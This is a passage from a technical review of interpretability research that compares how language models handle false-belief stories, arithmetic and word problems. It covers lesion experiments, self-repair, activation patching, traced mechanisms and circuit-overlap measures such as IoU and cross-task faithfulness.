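$$D = \frac{r - l}{r - g}$$

Here $r$ is accuracy after a random lesion, $l$ is accuracy after the lesion of interest, and $g$ is accuracy from guessing. In the model with general damage, the arithmetic lesion gives D = 14/28 for ToM, 28/56 for arithmetic and 20/40 for grammar, all equal to 0.5. In the model with shared units, the same lesion gives D = 0.5 for ToM and arithmetic but 0.025 for grammar.

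Without the grammar column, the arithmetic lesion would look identical in these two models. The model with general damage also reproduces the surprising result that Jamaa and colleagues report, since its arithmetic lesion harms ToM more than its ToM lesion does. The arithmetic lesion is more destructive overall, even though nothing in that model connects arithmetic with beliefs.

Grammar isn't a perfect control because grammar questions are short and fairly easy. A model with mild general damage might still answer them correctly but have trouble reading a long story. A question about the same story that requires no reasoning about beliefs, such as where the van was heading at first, would be a better control.

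### When other components hide the damage

A lesion can also understate how much a component mattered in the intact model, because later components sometimes change their output after the removal in a way that partly preserves the answer (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026). This is known as self-repair. The best-known cases include backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute more to the answer once the heads that normally supply it are gone.

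Some of this apparent repair may instead be a loss of suppression. One attention head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head responds by subtracting 1.5. Removing the component takes away the 3, but the later head then no longer subtracts 1.5. The score falls by only 1.5, half of what the component contributed, although no other component has taken over its work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests this explanation in four instruction-tuned models and in GPT-2 Small.

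Both effects can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), as researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the response of the backup heads grew and the suppression fell almost to zero.

Self-repair could help explain why the ToM lesions had so little effect, since they left 99% of the units intact. Neither lesion study measured self-repair, so this is a guess. Self-repair can't explain why a lesion does harm, but it could distort a comparison between two lesions. If a model compensates better for lost ToM units than for lost arithmetic units, the arithmetic units will look more important for ToM than they are. To check, researchers could hold later components at their normal activations during each lesion and see whether the difference between the lesions remains.

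### Double dissociations without modules

Even if each lesion mainly harmed the ability it targeted, that would not prove that the model has a module for each ability. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, made this point with a neural network that learned to map spellings to meanings. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the network had feed-forward connections, which carry information in one direction, and recurrent connections, which feed it back. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so the network made better use of the recurrent connections for them and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mostly impaired performance on abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones mostly impaired performance on concrete words.

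A neuropsychologist who saw this pattern in two patients would traditionally infer that one module handles abstract words and another handles concrete words, but the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word. *Commentary on Thomas* warns against applying that inference uncritically to any disorder, and the cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general guide to cognitive structure.

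Something similar could happen with ToM and arithmetic. A false-belief story is long, so the model may depend heavily on attention layers to carry information across it, while a short sum may depend more on feed-forward layers. Lesions to the two kinds of layer would then produce a double dissociation even if no unit specialised in beliefs or numbers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a comparable division within grammar. The units they identified for agreement were mostly in the outputs of feed-forward layers, while those for several rules that can link distant words were mostly in the outputs of attention layers.

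A double dissociation between ToM and arithmetic would still count against the view that both depend equally on the same units. Lesions to Plaut's network revealed two parts with different roles, though it would be a mistake to name those parts after the words they affected most. The modular view also requires that each ability still work without the other's units.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett present a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions harm two tests equally on average, but the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 6 points. Among 100 lesions, about two will harm the first test at least 12 points more than the second, and about two will do the reverse. Reporting only one of each would look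 like strong evidence for modules. This is a serious problem for neurologists, who can't choose how many patients they see with a given injury, but much less serious for researchers who study models, who can run hundreds of random lesions and see how often such differences arise.

### Grammar units that passed the test

The best defence of localizers is that they have worked elsewhere. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentence pairs for each point of grammar to select units, disabled those units, and tested the model on the other half. The model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so it didn't have to produce a letter. The table gives the average loss in accuracy in percentage points.

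| Lesion | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, zeroed | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1% of units, zeroed | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 5% of units, zeroed | 15.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| 1% of units, set to a mean | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

The 1% zeroing lesion did more than four times as much harm as a random one. At 5%, the random lesion was nearly as harmful, which suggests that lesions of that size damage a model whichever units they include. The effect also varied widely between models, with accuracy falling by 21 points in Gemma and 13 in Mistral, but by less than 6 in each of the other five and by less than 1 in DeepSeek. Earlier versions of Gemma and Mistral were also among the few models that the ToM lesion seemed to affect, so the method may suit some model families better than others.

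The mean replacement was hardly a test of the gentler method, though its result looks like a failure of that method. The researchers describe averaging over all units in all layers, instead of giving each unit its own average. In five of the seven models, this average was so close to zero that replacing units with it had nearly the same effect as setting them to zero. The larger harm from random units therefore probably comes from the other two models, Gemma and GPT-2 XL.

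These results show that a localizer with enough closely matched stimuli can find units that a model needs, but not that ToM or arithmetic has such units. Units that are identified consistently may also not be the ones a model needs most. Across points of grammar, the consistency of the units had only a weak, non-significant correlation with the harm done by lesions (r = 0.16, p = 0.18).

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, while agreement units shared only 6% to 8% with units for other grammatical rules. In Gemma, languages with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 57 languages. Overlap between localizers therefore seems to measure something real. But the researchers did not run a cross-task lesion, in which they would disable the units for one kind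 of agreement and test the model on another.

### Comparing overlap with chance

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shows how to test whether two lesions share more components than chance would predict, and that an overlap may mean little. The researchers searched 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble the speech of people with aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little that makes sense. The researchers used a classifier trained largely on patients' speech to assess how the lesioned models retold *Cinderella* or explained how to make a sandwich.

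If two lesions contain $|L_1|$ and $|L_2|$ of a model's $N$ heads, chance predicts that they share

$$\frac{|L_1|\,|L_2|}{N}$$

heads on average. For the *Cinderella* task in Llama-2-13B-chat, the Broca lesion had 101 of the 1,600 heads and the Wernicke lesion had 109, so we would expect about 7 in common. They shared 37. Across 13 such pairs of lesions, the total was 517 shared heads against 165 expected. The researchers then used a hypergeometric test, which gives the probability that two random sets of these sizes would share at least as many heads. The overlap was significant at the 1% level in 11 of the 13 pairs.

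One pair accounts for 220 of the shared heads, but the remaining pairs still share 297, compared with 70 expected. Ties in the ranking also inflated the overlap slightly, because the search added tied heads in the same order for both types. Excluding the tied heads left 383 shared heads, compared with 156 expected, and significant overlap in 9 pairs.

Removing heads that made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. This overlap probably reflects general damage more than shared machinery for two specific deficits. On new prompts, the lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers, yet the median lesioned model got only 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for intact models. An overlap between ToM and arithmetic units could likewise come from units that the model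 needs for almost any text. The parallel is imperfect because this search chose heads by the damage their removal caused, whereas a localizer chooses units by how they respond.

The researchers also used activation patching to test when the lesions took effect. They restored the normal outputs of all the lesioned heads while the model read the prompt, and disabled the heads only while it wrote its answer. This removed the targeted type of aphasia in 53 of 54 cases and raised the median score on the short questions from 4 to 8. Restoring a single head also often removed the targeted type, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled text and only 13% resembled normal speech. Removing a specific deficit therefore doesn't necessarily repair the model.

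The same technique could clarify why the arithmetic lesion harms ToM. Researchers could restore the arithmetic units while the model reads Julia's story and disable them only at the last token, where it chooses a letter. If accuracy recovered, the lesion probably disrupts how the model reads the story. If it didn't, the lesion disrupts the final step of choosing an answer, which may have little to do with either beliefs or arithmetic.

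## Whether the two tasks need the same computation

A lesion can show that a model needs certain parts for a task, but not what those parts do. Some researchers have therefore traced, step by step, how a model gets from a story to an answer about a belief, or from "36+59" to 95. Nobody appears to have traced both abilities in one study, so any claim about what the two computations share is inferred from separate experiments.

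### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character can't know. Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 blocks. It answered about 95% of the questions correctly when the story didn't mention who could see whom, and 92% when it did.

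The researchers propose that the model answers a question about Carla and the cup in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", while Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second". The researchers call these labels ordering IDs.
2. At the token for each drink, it stores the labels of the character and container that go with that drink, alongside the drink's own label.
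3. When it reads the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token. Attention heads there find the drink stored with matching labels and bring back that drink's label, "second".
4. It uses this label to find the second drink and bring back the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are both what the researchers call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label, keeps one (the address) beside information it may need later, and sends the other (the pointer) to the place where it will need that information. Attention then matches the two. A head at token $t$ gives an earlier token $s$ the weight

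$$\alpha_{t \to s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s'} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

where the query $q_t$ carries the pointer, the key $k_s$ carries the address, and $d$ is their length. If the scaled match is 4 for "coffee" and 1 for "beer", and we ignore all other tokens, the head gives "coffee" about 95% of its attention.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they read a story before they know the question. It makes sense to store everything with an address and fetch only what the question requires. The same reasoning applies to word problems, where the question also usually comes last.

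### Testing the lookbacks

The researchers tested each step with activation patching, using 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. In one experiment, the first story is the one above, where the right answer about Carla's cup is "coffee". In the second, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the final token's vector from the model's run on the second story into its run on the first.

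When they did this after block 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the drink itself. When they did it between blocks 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The ordering IDs explain this result. In the second story the vector holds the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. The answer "beer" would be hard to explain if the model only copied words from the story to the answer.

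Other experiments of this kind located the remaining steps:

| Information | Where the model holds it | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of characters and containers | Their own tokens in the story | 20–34 |
| Those labels, together with the drink's label | The drink's token | 33–38 |
| Label of the right drink | The final token | 34–52 |
| The right drink | The final token | after 56 |

Prakash and colleagues plot the success rates for these interventions block by block but state an exact rate only for the drink itself.

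If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the right answer about what she believes is in the bottle changes from "unknown" to "beer". The model handles this with a third lookback, in which it creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of this label to fetch information about the observed character. Patching only that sentence changed the answer in blocks 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after block 31. In between, only patching both changed the answer, as we would expect if the two copies of the label have to match. The researchers speculate that the model fetches the observed character's ordering ID.

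The same pattern appears in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Smaller models often can't do the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% without visibility sentences and only 31% with them, so the mechanism may be weak or missing in some models of the size used in the lesion studies.

A more serious limitation is that the main stories contain no false beliefs in the usual sense. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. Julia, by contrast, has a definite belief about the ice-cream van that has gone out of date. The researchers ran some of their tests on BigToM, a benchmark that includes false beliefs, and found what they call preliminary evidence of similar steps in similar blocks. They also found that the model stored the information for the two sets of stories in different subspaces (sets of directions in its activations, where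 each direction can combine many units).

### Separating beliefs from facts

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied texts in which belief and fact conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with about 7 billion parameters. In each model, they searched for a small subspace that controlled the answer, meaning that replacing its contents with those from another text would change the answer to the colour in that other text.

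A subspace that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 89% to 95% of the effect. This "value slot" therefore seems to hold a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. A second kind of subspace, which the researchers call a router, determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact. Suppose that in another text Anna believes the cup is green but it is really yellow. Copying the router's contents from a question about the real colour in that text into a question about Anna's belief in the first text should change the answer from blue to red, the real colour in the first text, not yellow. The researchers found this pattern in all three models.

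The model also seems to use the value slot for beliefs it has to infer. In some texts, it had to work out Anna's belief from what she had seen. In base models (those without instruction tuning), a subspace found with stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and a subspace found with inferred beliefs controlled stated ones, with 74% to 97% of the full effect. Changing whom the character saw flipped 99% of the inferred beliefs but hardly affected the stated ones.

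If this account is right, a word problem could plausibly use the same value slot as a belief story. The router is more likely to be something that belief stories need and most word problems don't. But it may not be specific to beliefs. Steele and colleagues say that a companion paper finds the same arrangement for counterfactual, fictional and past situations, which fits Sahin's finding that some attention heads treat outdated beliefs and photographs alike. A word problem that asks how many eggs Julia had yesterday might need something like the router too.

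These tests used a few sentence templates with short answers, mostly colours, and none required predicting what a character would do. A search for a subspace can also find one that changes the answer but that the model doesn't normally use. The researchers reduce this risk by comparing each subspace with random ones and checking that removing the routers affects ordinary answers.

Other methods suggest that models represent beliefs and facts separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues in which simple classifiers could separately decode a character's belief and the true state of the world from the attention heads of two 7-billion-parameter models. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models, although it studied explicitly attributed beliefs and not stories in which someone misses an event.

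### Binding in longer texts

Ordering IDs work well when a story has two characters, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that they become unreliable in longer lists. The study tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 pairs.

The patching experiments were designed so that three possible mechanisms would produce three different answers. In one example, the original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. If the vector patched in from the second text's final token carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original. If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer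 to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

Models used all three mechanisms. With 20 pairs, position alone determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. A formula combining all three predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

The four-step account above is therefore probably too simple for belief stories with more than a few characters. Shared machinery also becomes more plausible, since the same mixture appeared across ten kinds of binding task. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test false-belief stories or word problems that require calculation.

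### How a model does a sum

Models solve bare arithmetic problems very differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and two older models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activations from other problems to find which parts of each model affected the answer. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final token, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer.

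To check that they had found the relevant circuit, they kept it intact and set everything else to its average activation over many sums. They measured the result with a quantity called faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\text{none}}}{N_{\text{full}} - N_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $N$ is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The subscripts refer to the model with only the circuit intact, nothing intact, and everything intact. If $N$ were 0.976, 0.4 and 1 in these three cases, faithfulness would be $(0.976 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.96$, which is also the average the researchers report over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

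About 200 neurons per feed-forward layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for the model to get most arithmetic problems right. Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Several such neurons can together single out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another to those from 140 to 165, and a third to those ending in 8. Then 158 gets 3, and no other number gets more than 2.

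To test whether these neurons cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Zeroing neurons for several rules relevant to the same sum reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero. Even different kinds of arithmetic use partly different neurons. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to that operator.

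Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced features, which are patterns of activation that respond to a recognisable property of the text. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

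The same last-digit feature is active in some texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, the model predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which matches adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the Anthropic researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects the answer, though it comes from a single example. The result also suggests that the model has arithmetic machinery it can use wherever a text requires addition, which Julia's story doesn't.

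The model's own explanation can't replace tracing its computation. When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added the digits and carried the one, as a person would, but the researchers found that it used a different method.

### How a model solves a word problem

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, come closest to bridging the gap between stories and sums. One of their examples is the problem about the woman with the ducks. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make? The researchers examined Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at the token just before its answer and found four stages:

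| Stage | What the model has worked out | Reached by block | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | One amount comes in, two go out, and the rest is sold | 22 | Accuracy of classifiers that detect names and story words falls from 78% to 53%, about chance |
| Planning | (x − y − z) × u | 36 | Swapping in a problem with one step fewer now has little effect on the answer |
| Binding | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 | Accuracy of classifiers that detect the problem's numbers rises from chance to 77% |
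| Calculation | 18 | 80 | Accuracy of classifiers that detect the answer reaches 93% |

The binding stage resembles the lookbacks in belief stories because in both, attention brings information from earlier in the text to the final token. But in the word problem, the model discards names early at the answer position, whereas a model answering a question about Carla needs at least a label for her until it has found her drink.

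The planning stage depends on a set of attention heads in blocks 23 to 36. On problems the model had solved, removing 297 of these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%, while removing 297 random heads left it at 98%. In a sample of the resulting errors, 91% involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% after removing random heads. But the random heads came from outside these blocks, so the comparison doesn't show whether removing any 297 heads from the same blocks would have done similar damage.

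Qu and Gomes also added irrelevant clauses to the problems, which often made the model plan the wrong calculation. Doubling the output of 134 heads that normally counteract this effect corrected 51% of the errors, compared with 19% for random heads. In a false-belief story, the model also has to leave the van's actual location out of its answer. If the same heads help it disregard that location, changing their output should affect false-belief scores too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

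The four stages may not be specific to mathematics, since the researchers also found a staged pattern in questions that require combining several facts. However, they did not repeat their patching and head-removal experiments on those questions.

There seems to be no comparable account of how models solve algebra problems. The planning stage is probably the nearest equivalent, since the model sets up a formula there before filling in the numbers. Arithmetic may also divide this way, as Kisako and colleagues found different circuits for parsing an expression and for calculating its value.

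### A belief story and a word problem side by side

Two short texts begin the same way. Julia puts six eggs in a blue bowl and goes out. In the belief story, Tom moves the eggs to a red bowl, and the question is where Julia thinks they are. In the word problem, Tom takes two of the eggs, and the question is how many are left in the blue bowl. The table lists the steps each task seems to need, with the subtraction 6 − 2 on its own for comparison.

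| Step | Belief story | Word problem | Bare sum | Which could share machinery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind names to values | Eggs to the blue bowl, then the red one | Six to the blue bowl, two to Tom | Only the order of the numbers | Story and word problem |
| Work out who saw what | Julia missed the move | Not needed | Not needed | None |
| Keep belief apart from fact | Blue for Julia, red in fact | Not needed | Not needed | None |
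| Choose an operation | Not needed | Subtraction | Given by the minus sign | None |
| Retrieve values | Blue | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 | Story and word problem, perhaps all three |
| Calculate | Not needed | 4 | 4 | Word problem and sum |
| Choose an answer | Blue, not red | 4, not 6 or 2 | 4 | Perhaps all three |

Binding is the strongest candidate for shared machinery, because models use the mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for many tasks. Retrieval is more complicated, because the correct answer to the word problem is the current state of the bowl, but in the belief story the current location is the wrong answer. A question about where the eggs really are would be more like the word problem, because the model could answer it without considering what Julia saw.

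Retrieval also happens at different depths. In the belief stories, the answer reached the final token between blocks 52 and 56 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the word problems, the numbers reached the final token at about block 40 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, leaving 40 blocks for the calculation. Both models have 80 blocks, but the comparison is rough because the model versions, prompts and measurements differ. It suggests that the two tasks may use different attention heads for similar operations.

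Choosing an answer is the weakest candidate for a shared computation. The belief story's answer, "blue", is already in the text, so the model only has to find it and copy it. The number 4 appears nowhere in the word problem, so the model has to produce it from 6 and 2. Everything a language model does ends with one token scoring higher than the others, so this similarity is not evidence that the two tasks share a more specific computation.

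### Why bare sums and word problems may give different answers

A bare arithmetic problem and a belief story share little computation beyond moving information to the final token. If the traced mechanisms are typical, zeroing the heuristic neurons for subtraction should make the model fail at 6 − 2 but not affect its answer about Julia's belief. Disrupting the attention heads that bind names to values should impair performance on both the belief story and the word problem, but affect bare arithmetic much less. Researchers could therefore conclude that the two abilities are separate if they tested only bare arithmetic, or that they share a substrate if they tested only word problems, and either conclusion could be correct for the tasks used.

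The distinction also affects how to interpret the lesion experiments. Jamaa and colleagues selected their arithmetic units using bare sums, which hardly require binding names to values, so they probably missed most of the units involved in binding. Their arithmetic lesion also harmed ToM, but shared arithmetic is not a good explanation because nothing in the traced belief mechanism adds or subtracts. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that ToM lesions often harm entity tracking, which fits better with a shared binding mechanism.

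A lesion's effect on a word problem could also depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning and when the researchers apply the lesion. A model that has to answer the egg problem immediately must bind, plan and calculate before it produces its first token. If it writes "6 − 2 =" first, it has already done the binding, and the next step is close to simple arithmetic.

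## Whether different components can carry the same mechanism

The traced mechanisms suggest that a belief story and a bare sum share little computation, but they come from separate studies of different models. To compare tasks within one model, researchers can find the circuit for each task, the small part of the model that suffices to perform it, and test whether one task's circuit can also perform the other task. Two recent studies compare about ten tasks this way. Neither includes a false-belief task, so they provide only indirect evidence about ToM, but they show how a model's circuit for arithmetic relates to its circuits for other tasks.

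### Finding a circuit

A circuit search starts from pairs of inputs, one clean and one corrupted, that differ only slightly but have different right answers. For example, the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet" by "is". For a belief task, the clean input could be the story in which Julia doesn't see the van change course, and the corrupted input a version in which she does. Researchers also need a measure of how strongly the model favors the clean input's answer. A common choice is the logit difference, which in the first example is the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is".

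They then treat the model as a network of components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) joined by edges. Each component takes as input the sum of earlier components' outputs, so an edge runs from each component to every component in a later layer. Llama-3-8B, with 32 attention heads in each of its 32 blocks, has more than half a million edges. An edge matters for a task if replacing only that edge's value with its value from the corrupted input changes the metric.

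Testing every edge separately would take one run of the model per edge, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients instead. Both studies use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024. As Kisako and colleagues write it, the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ gets the score

$$s_{i \to j} \approx \frac{\Delta h_i^\top}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \nabla_{h_j}\, m\!\left(\tilde{x} + \frac{k}{T}(x - \tilde{x})\right)$$

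Here $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the clean and corrupted inputs, $\Delta h_i$ is the difference between what component $i$ writes for each, and $m$ is the metric. The gradient $\nabla_{h_j} m$ measures how fast the metric changes at component $j$. The formula averages this gradient over $T$ steps from the corrupted input to the clean one.

Suppose component $i$ outputs a single number, which is 2 higher on the clean input. If the gradients at five steps are 0.1, 0.6, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, their average is 0.5 and the edge scores 1.0. Plain edge attribution patching uses only the gradient at the clean input. If that gradient is 0.05, because the model already assigns high probability to its answer there, the same edge scores 0.1 and may be left out of the circuit.

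An edge scores zero if its sender produces the same output for both inputs. Like activation patching, circuit discovery would therefore miss components that track the van identically in both versions of Julia's story. The circuit for her story would still pass the sufficiency test, because the test fills in the rest of the model with activations from the corrupted story, which also track the van.

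The last step is to decide how many edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues keep the smallest number of top-ranked edges that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. Kisako and colleagues try this rule and two fixed sizes, the top 2.5% and the top 5%. Both teams rank edges by the absolute value of the score, so a circuit can include edges that work against the right answer.

### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

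The intersection over union of two circuits counts the edges they share and gives every edge the same weight. Cross-task faithfulness measures instead how well the circuit for task B performs task A. The researchers run the model on a clean input from task A, but every edge outside B's circuit carries its value from task A's corrupted input. Faithfulness is then

$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{A \leftarrow B} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

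where $m_{A \leftarrow B}$ is the metric in this mixed run, and the other two values come from ordinary runs on the clean and corrupted inputs. A score of 1 means that B's circuit does task A as well as the whole model does, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run.

Two circuits can have a low IoU and high faithfulness, or the reverse. Suppose the logit difference for task A is 3 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one, and the circuits for A and B have 100 edges each. If they share 10 edges, the IoU is 10/190, or about 5%. Those 10 edges may still account for most of the circuit's effect on task A, so that the mixed run reaches a logit difference of 2 and faithfulness is (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. If the circuits instead share 90 edges, the IoU is 90/110, or about 82%. However, one of the 10 edges in A's circuit that are missing from B's may be the only route by which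 the answer reaches the final token. The logit difference then stays at −2, and faithfulness is 0.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a less extreme disagreement when it compared circuits for variants of the same task. For two variants of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits had an IoU of 0.46. One variant's circuit recovered 96% of the performance on the other variant, but the other's circuit recovered only 39% of the performance on the first. IoU is symmetric, so it can't reveal this kind of difference, which one would expect if one ability depended on another but not the reverse.

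In the same work, circuits for variants of one task had an average IoU of between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. A ToM circuit and an arithmetic circuit with an IoU of 0.4 would therefore be about as similar as some pairs of circuits for variants of one task, even though most of the edges in their union would belong to only one of them.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out edges that work against the answer. If helpful edges add 5 to the metric and harmful ones subtract 2, the whole model gains 3, while a circuit with only the helpful edges gains 5 and scores 1.67. Hanna and colleagues point out that this can also produce a high cross-task score. Small denominators can also inflate the average. If a circuit gains 0.5 on a pair of inputs whose clean and corrupted values differ by only 0.1, that pair scores 5, and the average over ten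 pairs is 0.5 even if the other nine score 0.

### Grammar and reasoning circuits in five models

Hanna and colleagues wanted to know whether LLMs separate formal linguistic competence from functional competence, as the human brain seems to. They found circuits in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Five of their tasks were formal: making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", choosing between "never" and "ever", naming the category a word belongs to, and forming the plural of an invented noun. The other five were functional:

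| Functional task | What the model reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Alice and Bob go to a store, and Alice gives a bottle of water to someone | Bob |
| Entity Tracking | A list of which object is in which box, then a question about one box | The object in that box |
| Colored Objects | A list of coloured things on a table, then a question about one of them | Its colour |
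| Greater-Than | A war that began in 1842 and ended in the year 18… | Any number from 43 to 99 |
| Country-Capital | France, whose capital… | Paris |

The circuits were small, from 0.71% of a model's edges for verb agreement to 3.00% for Colored Objects, averaged over models. The table gives the median similarity between circuits for two different tasks.

| Pair of tasks | IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
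|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The median IoU over all pairs was also 0.11, well above the 0.015 or so expected for two random circuits with 3% of the edges each. But two functional (reasoning) circuits typically overlapped no more with each other than with formal (grammar) ones.

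Cross-task faithfulness matches that distinction better. Functional circuits worked better on other functional tasks than on formal ones, and an algorithm that grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them put the formal tasks together. The grouping was clearer for circuits built from whole components or single neurons instead of edges. But the scores are low, with a median of 0.14, so a functional circuit usually recovers only about a seventh of the model's performance on another functional task. If false-belief reasoning behaves like a typical functional task, we should expect its circuit to be of little use for arithmetic.

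It may not be typical. Indirect object identification, Entity Tracking and Colored Objects had an average pairwise IoU of 0.27, perhaps because all three require the model to keep track of a situation. Belief stories and word problems require this too.

Some of the overlap comes from the feed-forward layers, all of which appeared in every task's circuit. When Hanna and colleagues left these layers out of the comparison, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The remaining parts therefore overlapped nearly as much, in proportion, as the whole circuits had.

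The backbone also explains why a count of shared components can mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. In Gemma-2 models, the EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks shared most of their components, with IoUs from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Neuron-level circuits had IoUs of at most 0.19 in every model, except between two closely related sets of exam questions. A comparison of ToM with arithmetic could probably find either a shared circuit or separate ones, depending on the size of the components counted.

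The answer format can also affect how much circuits overlap. With another attribution method, two of the tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86 with a colour-copying task, and all three shared a multiple-choice format. A circuit comparison that used lettered answers for both ToM and mathematics, as Jamaa and colleagues did in their lesion experiments, would probably find considerable overlap in the components that select the answer letter.

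### Greater-Than and Entity Tracking as stand-ins

Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models are generally poor at it, and a circuit search needs a task that the model can do. This reason is weaker for simple stories, since the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 81% on false-belief questions in the earlier lesion experiments. Their main experiment comes closest to our question in comparing Greater-Than, a task about numbers, with Entity Tracking, a task about which object is in which box. Like Entity Tracking, a belief story requires the model to remember where things are.

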